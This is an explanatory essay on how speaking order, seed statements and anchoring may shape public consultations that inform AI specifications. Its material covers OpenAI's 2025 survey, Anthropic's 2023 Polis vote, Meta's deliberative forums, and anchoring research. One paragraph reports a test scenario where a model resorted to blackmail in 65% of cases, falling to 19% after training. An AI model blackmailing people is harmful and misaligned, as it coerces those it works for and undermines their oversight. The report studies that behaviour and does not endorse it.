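# How Speaking Order and Anchoring Affect Public Deliberation on AI Behavior

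## Public deliberation on AI behavior and the argument about order

Companies that build AI systems write down how those systems should behave, and some have asked the public to help. When a group settles a question, the outcome may depend on the order in which its members give their opinions as well as on the opinions themselves. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied this effect in juries, expert panels and citizens' meetings. No experiment seems to have varied the order in a group that sets rules for AI, so most conclusions about such groups come from research in other settings.

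### Model specifications and what they do

A *model specification* is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its specification a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. According to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026), only these two developers have a stand-alone public document of this kind.

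The Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. In one of its worked examples, reproduced in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first counts as a violation. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has fewer rules and more explanation. It generally favors cultivating judgment and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases.

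The text affects behavior mainly through training. In Anthropic's original method, called Constitutional AI, a grader model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt is more consistent with a given principle, and those choices are used to train the model. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank responses, and trains later versions on the results. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and tests them against it.

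The cleanest evidence of how much a constitution's wording matters comes from a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner organization, the Collective Intelligence Project, built a constitution from the votes of about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the company then trained two small models by the same procedure, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. The two texts shared roughly half of their concepts and values. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, a difference Anthropic called clear but small. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it later thought was probably a mistake. Some of the public's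 principles may have been irrelevant to every prompt, so the experiment may understate the effect of the wording.

Later results look stronger. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate run on a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through further training. Because the training included stories, though, the drop in blackmail can't be attributed to the constitution's wording alone.

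A specification can also leave a lot open. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values and put them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. The researchers also had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models had complied with the Model Spec. All five failed together in 0.7% of cases where they gave similar answers and in 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most. The researchers traced such failures to principles that contradict each other or allow more than one reading. The requests were designed to be hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They still suggest a limit on what public deliberation can achieve, because a group that changes a vague sentence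 may change very little about what the model does.

### Why developers ask the public, and three ways of asking

Employees write most of this text. McMullan and Frazier point out that any edit affects everything a future model learns, and that no democratic process backs the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) makes a similar case for seeking outside views, arguing that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone and that defaults are powerful even where users can change them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore adds that public input can improve a model, citing the lower bias scores from 2023. She also complains that Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution with help from outside experts and Claude, but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

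"Asking the public" covers three rather different activities, and order enters each in its own way.

In a **survey answered alone**, each person responds in private and never learns what the others think. OpenAI's 2025 project took this form, with participants ranking possible responses to a prompt and explaining their rankings. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or text on later judgements, whoever supplied it. It can still occur in these surveys, even though they have no speaking order, because somebody chose the prompts and responses that participants saw.

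In an **online vote on written statements**, people read and vote on short proposals and may add their own, as in Anthropic's 2023 project. Nobody speaks, but some proposals are available earlier than others, and software selects which ones each participant sees.

In a **live discussion**, people talk in real time and then give their opinions. Meta has sponsored several. Landemore describes one from 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and two later ones on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants.

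*Deliberation*, strictly speaking, is a process in which people exchange reasons before they give a final opinion or vote. This includes live discussions but not private surveys. Anthropic also called its online vote deliberation, though participants responded to proposals mostly by voting on them. Findings about juries therefore apply fairly directly to Meta's forums, but only by analogy to an online vote. For a private survey, only the research on anchoring is of much use.

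### What counts as an order effect

An *order effect* occurs when a group would decide on a different rule if the same people gave the same reasons in a different sequence. In symbols, let R(P, C, s) be the rule that people P reach when their contributions C come in sequence s. There is an order effect if R(P, C, s) ≠ R(P, C, s′) for some sequences s and s′.

Suppose twelve people discuss the tobacco case and must decide whether an assistant should raise ethical concerns before it helps with a legal but harmful business. A nurse who has cared for lung cancer patients speaks first in one run, and a shopkeeper who hates being lectured by software speaks first in the other. Both speak in each run and make the same points. If the group recommends a warning in the first run but not in the second, the speaking order made the difference. If the nurse had been absent from the second run, the difference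 could be due to who took part rather than the order in which they spoke.

Experimenters can randomly assign many similar groups to different speaking orders and compare the results, but they can't rerun one group with its memory wiped. Researchers therefore can't identify the order effect in a consultation held once with one group, however good the transcript is.

In live discussion, speaking order can change what people contribute. A participant who came intending to object may keep quiet after three others have agreed. Excluding such cases would be odd, because silencing people is one of the main ways order could do damage. For live groups, it makes more sense to hold fixed the people and the reasons they arrived with, and to count what they leave unsaid as part of the effect. Some dependence on order is healthy, since a rebuttal has to follow the claim it rebuts, so the useful comparisons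 are between orders that would have been equally sensible.

### Chance variation and systematic bias

An order effect can be noise, or it can push the same way every time. A small model shows why this matters. Let each participant arrive with a rating from 0 (the assistant should never raise concerns) to 10 (it always should), and let m be the group's average. Suppose the group's decision D ends up a fraction w of the way from that average toward the first speaker's rating, x₁:

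D = (1 − w)m + w·x₁, and therefore D − m = w(x₁ − m).

As an invented example, suppose w is 0.2 and ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 2.5. If the organizers draw the first speaker by lot, the error averages out to zero over many groups, and its typical size in one group is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points. Averaging 25 separate groups reduces that to 0.5/√25 = 0.1 points. This error is *chance variation*, which shrinks as the number of groups grows.

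Now suppose that the first speaker always has a rating of 8, in groups whose average rating is 5. The error is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points in every group, so it stays at 0.6 whether there are 25 groups or 2,500. This *systematic bias* could arise because confident people, or people used to meetings, tend to speak first. It could also come from a text, such as the company's current draft or the *seed statements* that organizers show participants at the start.

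Drawing the speaking order by lot turns the bias into chance variation but does not reduce the pull, w. That variation is harmless only if someone averages the results of several assemblies, and a developer that runs one assembly and writes one document has only one result.

### The argument

The case for worrying about order has four premises:

1. Public processes influence the written rules for AI behavior.
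2. Participants meet opinions in an order that merit does not fix.
3. Early opinions therefore gain extra weight.
4. That weight survives aggregation, the step that turns individual opinions into one collective result.

So the rules partly reflect the order.

The public has had a small influence on the rules so far. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that pilot studies with around 1,000 people directly informed some modifications. After its later survey, OpenAI adopted some proposed changes, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Staff reviewed everything, so an order effect among participants could have changed the rules only if staff, who had their own opinions, accepted the resulting proposals. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's constitution, but it sought feedback on its 2026 constitution from experts and ran no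 comparable public process. The argument about order would be much stronger if developers adopted Landemore's proposal for a global consultation.

Something other than merit almost certainly determines the speaking order, since nobody can rank the opinions before hearing them. More confident people raise their hands first, a moderator goes around the table, or an algorithm chooses who speaks.

The argument's weak point is its inference that an arbitrary speaking order gives some opinions extra weight. Patient listeners could hear opinions in any order and still weigh them equally, so the inference needs a mechanism. Researchers have proposed several, which people often group together as "anchoring". A starting point may distort later judgements, people may sensibly copy earlier speakers, or they may want to fit in. The last speaker might also have an advantage over the first because listeners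 heard them most recently, so only evidence can settle whether order matters and which position it favors.

Whether the extra weight from speaking order affects the final result depends on how participants' views are combined. Members of a live group all hear the same conversation, so any bias it creates may push many of them in the same direction, and counting their votes won't correct that. Averaging across many groups with different speaking orders would remove much of the bias. A threshold can make the problem worse. If a rule needs 60% support to be adopted, an order effect that raises support from 58% to 61% determines whether it is adopted.

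### If values have no correct answer

One objection is that speaking order can't lead a group astray on a question with no correct answer, which would make evidence about order effects irrelevant. A jury can be led astray because it can convict an innocent person, but the tobacco question seems different. OpenAI, explaining why a more intelligent model would still need a specification, writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". On this view, the group that heard the nurse first and the group that heard the shopkeeper first arrived at two acceptable rules.

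This argument applies to fewer disputes than it seems to, because many disputes about specifications depend partly on facts. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether permissive rules could enable mass-scale manipulation, and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. Those questions have answers, and a group can get them wrong. A specification can also contain contradictions, which are defects regardless of anyone's values.

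Even if the objection is right about everything else, an arbitrary or unequal influence is still objectionable. A company that consults the public is claiming that the outcome reflects what the participants think, and that claim can be false even if no moral claim is true. The standard for judging the outcome is the participants' own opinions after they have heard the reasons, with each person counting equally. Similarly, most people don't believe that an election has a correct winner, but they would still reject a rule that counted the first hundred ballots double.

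The reply is strongest against systematic bias, where some kinds of people have more say than others before anyone speaks. If the company's own draft always comes first, the company may partly be getting its own opinion back, presented as the public's.

The reply is weaker against chance variation. When organizers draw the order by lot, everyone has the same chance of going first, which removes most of the complaint about inequality, but the arbitrariness remains. People accept lotteries for some purposes, such as choosing jurors or breaking ties, but they know that a lottery is taking place. If another draw would have reversed the result, organizers who present it as the considered view of the public have misdescribed what they did. How much that matters depends on the size of the effect and on what the result will decide. A shift of half a point on a ten-point scale, averaged over dozens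 of groups, would hardly be worth fixing, but it might be in a single assembly voting on a hard rule.

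## Where order enters the public processes held so far

No public consultation so far has clearly had both a speaking order and influence over the rules. OpenAI's survey led to changes in a specification that the company uses, but the participants never spoke to one another. In Meta's forums, thousands of people spoke in turn, but no company seems to have announced a change to a specification as a result. Even when participants don't speak, order can enter through what the organizers show them first.

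### OpenAI's survey

In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts without being asked to read the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking, scored some pre-written rubrics (criteria for judging a response) and wrote their own.

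OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by building a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same four responses according to the Spec. The participants and the ranker agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is imprecise because the Spec leaves so much to interpretation. OpenAI also notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

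The supplied material could still have affected the answers. OpenAI picked prompts for which the ideal behavior is a matter of opinion, generated three responses to cover a range of realistic views, and added a fourth from its GPT-4o model. If all four responses to the tobacco prompt had included the business plan and differed only in tone, a participant who wanted a refusal would have had none to rank first. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that the prompts it selected in advance "shaped the feedback".

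The rubrics may have had a similar influence. If participants followed the sequence in OpenAI's description, they scored the company's criteria before writing their own, and anchoring experiments give some reason to expect that the scoring affected what they wrote. OpenAI does not report whether it shuffled the prompts or the responses.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give a rough idea of how much the choice of prompts might matter. They developed Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for drafting a constitution from people's existing writing. Half of the principles come from the reasons people gave for preferring one response to another, and half come from open statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more candidate principles, software groups similar candidates, the model summarizes the most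 typical ones in each group, and a scoring rule picks the final ten.

The researchers found fairness mentioned in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the open statements, safety in 2.5% and 10.7%, and tone in 3.6% and 25.5%. People comparing two responses write about what those responses contain, and an already well-behaved model seldom produces anything unsafe for them to criticize. Different people wrote the reasons and the open statements, and for different purposes, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's choice of contentious prompts would have reduced the problem, but people were still unlikely to mention a worry that none of the prompts raised.

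Presentation also affected how people judged the finished constitution. Bell and colleagues showed 51 people, in random order, their grounded constitution and one that a model had inferred from preferences without reasons. For their own use, 41 preferred the grounded one. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both documents, and their agreement with the two sets did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. They also regard the output as a draft that developers should take back to the people concerned, because the scoring rule selects principles that those people have never seen.

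OpenAI skipped that step and did not check its final proposals with the participants. It produced the proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. In the other, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the ranker, drafted changes, and kept those that increased agreement. OpenAI gave the model large batches of conversations and also one conversation at a time, and the resulting proposals overlapped substantially. This is mildly reassuring, since models that draft proposals can have order effects of their own, but the comparison did not test whether the sequence of conversations mattered.

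The survey did change the Model Spec, after OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists political content as one of the areas updated. OpenAI was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, so the public process influenced mostly the less fundamental rules.

### Anthropic's vote on Polis

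For their 2023 project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. A participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

Anthropic recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that a constitution couldn't implement, which left 275 statements. That is about 38 votes per person, so a typical participant judged only roughly one in seven of the remaining statements, and it matters which ones they saw.

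The organizers posted 21 seed statements before anyone arrived. They based seven on Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote the others to cover a range of views. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. The first participants therefore had to vote on every seed statement before adding any of their own.

Anthropic thought it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. The published lists partly support this. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear in the 75 principles of the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements. The cut-off for inclusion was slightly above the median score, so a little under half of all statements passed. The seeds therefore seem to have done about as well as the rest. None of the eight seeds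 that Anthropic had marked as potentially controversial was included.

Five of the nine surviving statements came from Anthropic's own constitution, including rules against endorsing torture and against threatening humanity. Participants may well have proposed the same rules unprompted. Anthropic's argument concerns who voted on the seeds, but seeds can also affect what people write. The organizers used them for that reason, after pilots without seeds left participants confused and produced proposals outside the project's scope. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), facilitators use seed statements to help frame the dimensions of a discussion. Anthropic would have had to run the consultation again with different seeds to measure how the seeds affected what participants wrote.

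### How Polis chooses the next statement

Once voting starts, software picks the next statement for each person. It makes a weighted random draw, in which a statement with a higher priority has a better chance. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for a statement's priority:

Priority = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, and S is the share who pass. E measures how much the statement helps locate people among the camps of opinion. N is the number of votes so far.

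The last factor favors new statements. It equals 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after 15 votes and about 1.1 after 30. Polis sets both A and S to one half for a statement with no votes. A new statement is about ten times as likely to come up next as an old one that 80% of voters support and 10% pass on, if E is zero for both.

Because the formula includes A, early votes affect how often a statement is shown later. Suppose two statements have five votes each, no passes and the same E, but four voters agreed with the first and only one agreed with the second. The first is about six times as likely to come up next, even though the difference in agreement may be due to who happened to be online. The harm is limited because a statement's final score depends on the proportion of voters who agree and not directly on how many voted, so an unlucky statement can still recover, though more slowly.

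Passing is a more ambiguous signal. People may pass on a statement because it is badly written, but *Comment Routing*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, mentions a debate about whether they also pass on expert opinions that use technical language. If they do, a carefully worded rule about laboratory safety might reach fewer voters than a vague one about being kind.

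Organizers decide whether voters can see the tallies. They can show participants a short list of popular and divisive statements, show a map of the opinion groups, or hide the results. Small and colleagues accept that a display might influence votes, but knew of no study that had measured the effect. The Computational Democracy Project also recognizes, in *Criticisms of the Methodology*, that showing results during the vote opens the method to criticism. Anthropic used a modified version of the site. It describes instructions and voting options on the voting screen but no results, though it doesn't explicitly say that the display was off. If the results were hidden, other people's proposals could still influence participants, but participants couldn't follow the majority.

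### What happens to late statements

Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis remains sensitive to timing even though it boosts new statements. Early statements collect more votes, and people who vote early never see later statements unless they come back. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* describes a partial remedy, which is to stop accepting statements halfway through, for instance after the first week of a two-week vote. Every statement then has time to collect votes, but people who arrive in the second week can only vote on statements, not propose them.

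A shortage of votes can keep a popular statement out of a constitution. Anthropic's analysis divided participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. If *a* out of *n* voters in a group agree, Polis estimates the rate as (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which pulls statements with few votes toward one half. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with four votes from each group, all in favor, scores (5/6)² = 0.69 and fails. One more favorable vote from each group raises the score to (6/7)² = 0.73, and the statement passes.

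Less popular statements need many more votes to pass. One with 87% support in both groups would need about 36 votes from each. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, so the problem probably affected only those that arrived very late.

Timing could also determine the wording of a rule. If moderators keep the earliest of several similar statements, everyone votes on the first writer's wording. Anthropic does not report which versions its moderators kept. Wording mattered in one consultation that Small and colleagues describe, in which people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss regulating Uber. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that the taxi service could be better.

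The project shows several ways order could influence a written constitution. It does not show that order changed a product's rules, because the project involved only a research model.

### Live discussion in Meta's forums

Meta's forums had a speaking order. They took place on a video platform that Stanford researchers built for small-group discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports more than 30,000 participants on the platform by the end of 2025. The organizers assigned 7,863 people to 890 rooms for the 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, and 1,602 people to 166 rooms for the 2023 forum on generative AI. Published results cover fewer people because they include only those who completed the surveys before and after the discussions.

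*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which participants first answer a survey in private. They then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and join a randomly assigned room, typically with 5 to 12 people. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole room can see, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. The group can vote to move on to the next proposal. At the end, it drafts and ranks questions for a panel of experts, who answer in a plenary session. After the last plenary, participants answer the survey again.

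This order depends very little on merit. The organizers write the agenda and the briefing, and whoever joins the queue first speaks first. If confident people tend to join first, this creates a systematic bias. The designers tried a weighted queue that distributed speaking turns slightly more equally, but preferred a simple queue because participants could see how it worked. They also added private nudges that encourage quiet people to speak and can suggest arguments the group has neglected. The platform did not show these nudges between February 2025 and February 2026.

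Other features make it harder for early speakers to dominate. There are no public votes on the proposals, and the group doesn't have to agree. Everyone gives their final answers privately in a survey, so they can disagree with the first speaker without telling the room. Participants also give a first opinion before the discussion, which provides a record of what each person thought before hearing anyone else.

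The large number of rooms also reduces the effect of chance. The 2023 forum had four sessions, with roughly 40 rooms in each. In the earlier invented example, averaging over 40 rooms would cut the typical error from half a point to about 0.08 points. It would not remove influences that all the rooms share, such as a fixed agenda order or a plenary where everyone hears the same expert first. Gelauff and colleagues' log of software changes records when the platform randomized the order of questions and of arguments for and against.

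The forums changed people's opinions, which is a precondition for an order effect. Goyal and colleagues measured how much the ranking of participants, from most in favor of a proposal to most against, changed between two surveys. They did the same for control groups that answered both surveys but had no briefing or discussion. The ranking changed more among forum participants on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The comparison covers the whole event, so the briefing and the experts may have caused some of the change.

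A third event was a 2021 deliberation on politics and climate with American colleges and universities. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements by 617 participants in 116 groups. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, even after the researchers accounted for initial opinions. This link was only slightly weaker among people who had not spoken on the topic. It was stronger where speakers gave better reasons, but new information made no comparable difference.

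This looks more like persuasion than copying, but the study is observational and can't establish either. It also measures the total support voiced during a discussion, so it can't show whether the first statement had more influence than the tenth.

### The forum on AI agents and the rounds since

In November 2025 Meta held another forum, this time with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the results for 503 people in India and the United States, who discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do. They supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let agents act if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to fit their culture, but would rather state their preferences directly than have the software infer them from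 location or language.

A specification answers questions like these, but Meta does not report that any company changed one as a result. None of the six companies had a stand-alone public specification by McMullan and Frazier's count, so they may have had no such document to change. The results could have influenced their products in ways they haven't published.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran a parallel round of its Global Dialogues, an international series of public consultations on AI. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the round asked how far people would trust agents. CIP's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those who have used insights from the Dialogues. These organizations used the insights to question their assumptions and plan evaluations, which falls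 short of rewriting a specification.

No public round held in 2026 seems to have changed a specification either. In March OpenAI wrote that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment, but it does not appear to have run a second survey since. CIP planned to turn the Global Dialogues into a permanent program during the year.

### A model as mediator

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, removes speaking order among participants. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private, and a language model drafts group statements from these opinions. The members then rate the drafts and criticize the leading one, and the model revises it.

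Nobody speaks first, but order still enters in two places. The model receives the written opinions in some sequence, which could affect its draft. Everyone then responds to this draft, and a member whose concern is missing has to ask for it to be added. The researchers tested the system on British political and social questions, and no AI developer appears to have used it to write a specification.

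### Data that could test for order effects

Anthropic's project offers the most promising public data. The company released the anonymized votes and the code it used to build the constitution. Polis draws statements partly at random, so whether a participant saw a given seed before or after a given proposal depended partly on chance. If the files record the time of each vote, researchers could compare the votes of people who saw the two in different orders, as long as they account for the weights in the draw. They could also repeat the selection without the seeds to see which other statements would have replaced them. No reanalysis can show what statements people would have written if they had seen different seeds.

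OpenAI published its survey data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. If the data record where each response appeared on the screen, researchers could check whether people ranked a response higher when it appeared first. They could also compare participants' own rubrics with the pre-written ones for the same prompt. Neither analysis would show the effect of prompts that OpenAI left out.

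Only data from live discussions could test for an advantage in speaking first. Stanford's platform records when each turn starts and ends, and the first survey provides each room's average opinion, m, and the first speaker's own opinion, x₁. Researchers could then plot how far each room moved, D − m, against the first speaker's initial distance from the average, x₁ − m. The slope would be an imperfect estimate of w, the pull of the first speaker, because people choose when to join the queue, and those who join first may be better informed or more persuasive no matter when they speak.

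The Meta forums are poorly suited to measuring the effect of who spoke first. Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match the forums' transcripts to the survey questions. The 2021 deliberation has eight matching questions, but none is about AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence their users' views, reuses answers from 393 American participants in the 2023 forum on 17 proposals about chatbots. Those answers show what people thought before and after the forum, which is not enough to isolate the effect of speaking order.

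| Process | What comes first | Who chose it | Was the order randomized or reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Prompts with four responses, then pre-written rubrics | OpenAI, partly using its models | No report of randomization |
| Anthropic's Polis vote, 2023 | 21 seed statements for the earliest participants, a mixture of statements for later ones | The organizers, then participants and the routing software | Weighted random draw with a published formula |
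| Meta's forums, 2022 and 2023 | A private survey and a briefing, then whoever joins the queue first | The organizers, then the participants | Random assignment to rooms, self-chosen speaking order, recorded turns |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | The same sequence, on the same platform | The organizers, then the participants | Self-chosen speaking order, recorded turns |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Each person's private opinion, then a draft by the model | The participants, then the model | No speaking order among participants |
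| Grounded Constitutional AI, 2026 | Pairs of responses for some people, an open question for others | The creators of the two datasets | Random order only when people compared the finished constitutions |

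## Anchoring: how a starting point pulls later judgements

Many participants in these consultations saw seed statements and pre-written rubrics before they had written anything of their own. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how a starting point affects later judgements, mostly using numerical estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and that they usually adjust too little. Different starting points therefore produce different estimates, each too close to its starting point. The paper calls this anchoring.

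Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy use "anchoring" more loosely in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, applying it to any discussion in which early speakers influence the outcome more than later ones. This *first-speaker advantage* can arise without any starting value. It needs a different remedy from the pull of a starting value, since shuffling the speaking order doesn't remove the influence of a number printed at the top of the page.

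### The wheel experiment

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate of the African share was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

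The psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors. In this case, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

In the wheel experiment, the experimenters told participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel, which more or less asked them to use it. The result therefore doesn't prove that any stray number will distort a judgement, though people often cite it as proof.

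An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which gave the descending group a higher starting point. Since only the sequence differed between the groups, this is an order effect within a single person's reasoning.

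### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version of this explanation. In this version, a person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, moves a step away if it isn't, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Usually a range of values seems plausible, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Someone who would accept anything from 25% to 45% as the African share would stop at 25% when starting from 10%, and at 45% when starting from 65%.

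If each step has size s and takes time p, and the person stops after n steps, the adjustment after time t is

adjustment(t) = s × ⌊t/p⌋ if t < n × p, and s × n otherwise,

where ⌊t/p⌋ is the number of whole steps completed so far. The model predicts that people in a hurry will end up closer to the anchor, as long as the deadline arrives before they would have stopped anyway.

Röseler and colleagues tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Their estimates were about 1,570 km longer after a high hint than after a low one, although the rivers were about equally long on average. People with a two-minute limit finished in roughly half the time, but the hints did not influence them significantly more. They reported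 feeling hardly more hurried than the others, so this study isn't decisive alone. However, the other three, which limited the time for each question, found no effect of time limits on anchoring either.

The rival explanation, suggested by Chapman and Johnson (1999) in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, is that an anchor makes people think of features it shares with the thing they are judging, and makes the differences harder to think of. Someone who has just considered whether the African share could be 65% may have thought of many African countries and still have them in mind when making an estimate. On this account, asking people why the anchor might be wrong should help more than giving them extra time, and an unrelated number should have little effect because it brings no relevant evidence to mind.

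Knowing which explanation is right would help organizers, but neither is well supported. Röseler and colleagues report that other researchers have falsified selective accessibility, the best-known version of the recall account. They would also discard the current model of insufficient adjustment, though they still consider some kind of adjustment the most promising idea.

### How well the effect replicates

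The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for its explanations. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. One of their four anchoring questions asked for the population of Chicago. The average answer was about 1.0 million among people told that the city has more than 200,000 inhabitants, and about 3.0 million among people told that it has fewer than 5 million. The index calculated from these averages, instead of medians, is about 0.4, close to the result from the wheel. Both statements were true, though, and someone who knows nothing about Chicago could reasonably take "fewer than 5 million" as a hint that the answer is in the millions.

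The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results. The average effect, measured by Hedges' g, is 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the higher-anchor group gives a higher answer than a random person from the lower-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results.

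That average is a poor guide to any particular setting, because around 94% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The effect tends to be smaller or absent when the anchor is random, merely appears nearby, or measures something other than the quantity being judged. Effects are also smaller in studies that offer incentives, contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman found with the wheel.

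### Prices, damages and other judgements of value

Many disputes about AI rules depend on what people value rather than on a fact like a city's population. Prices are a useful test of whether anchoring affects such judgements, because nobody else can tell a person how much a bottle of wine is worth to them.

In an early experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used digits from people's social security numbers as anchors for the prices they would pay for a series of products. People with anchors in the top fifth named prices 2.16 to 3.03 times as high as people in the bottom fifth. Their later choices were consistent with the prices they had first named, a pattern the researchers called "coherent arbitrariness". A group writing rules might similarly let an arbitrary draft settle its first decision and then decide related cases consistently with it. The finished document would look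 principled even though its starting point was arbitrary.

Later experiments found weaker anchoring. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) had 316 students roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. The students said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price was associated with an increase of about two cents in the lowest acceptable price, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of the confidence interval was 14 cents, while an effect as strong as the wheel's would have been 36 cents.

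Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies that used real payments, including their own. Anchors had a sizable effect when people could take them as informative and none when they were plainly random, though the finding about random anchors rests on only two papers. Social security digits fall in between, because about a third of the people in Chapman and Johnson's research thought the digits were informative. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that people mistake a random number for relevant information, rather than the number simply imprinting itself on the mind. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a larger meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect on prices, smaller than the early studies had reported.

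The null result with dice offers little reassurance about public consultations, where the starting points aren't random. A company's draft, an expert's suggestion and another participant's rating all look informative, and often they are, so moving toward them can be sensible. But if the company wants to know what people would think without its influence, that movement defeats part of the purpose of consulting them.

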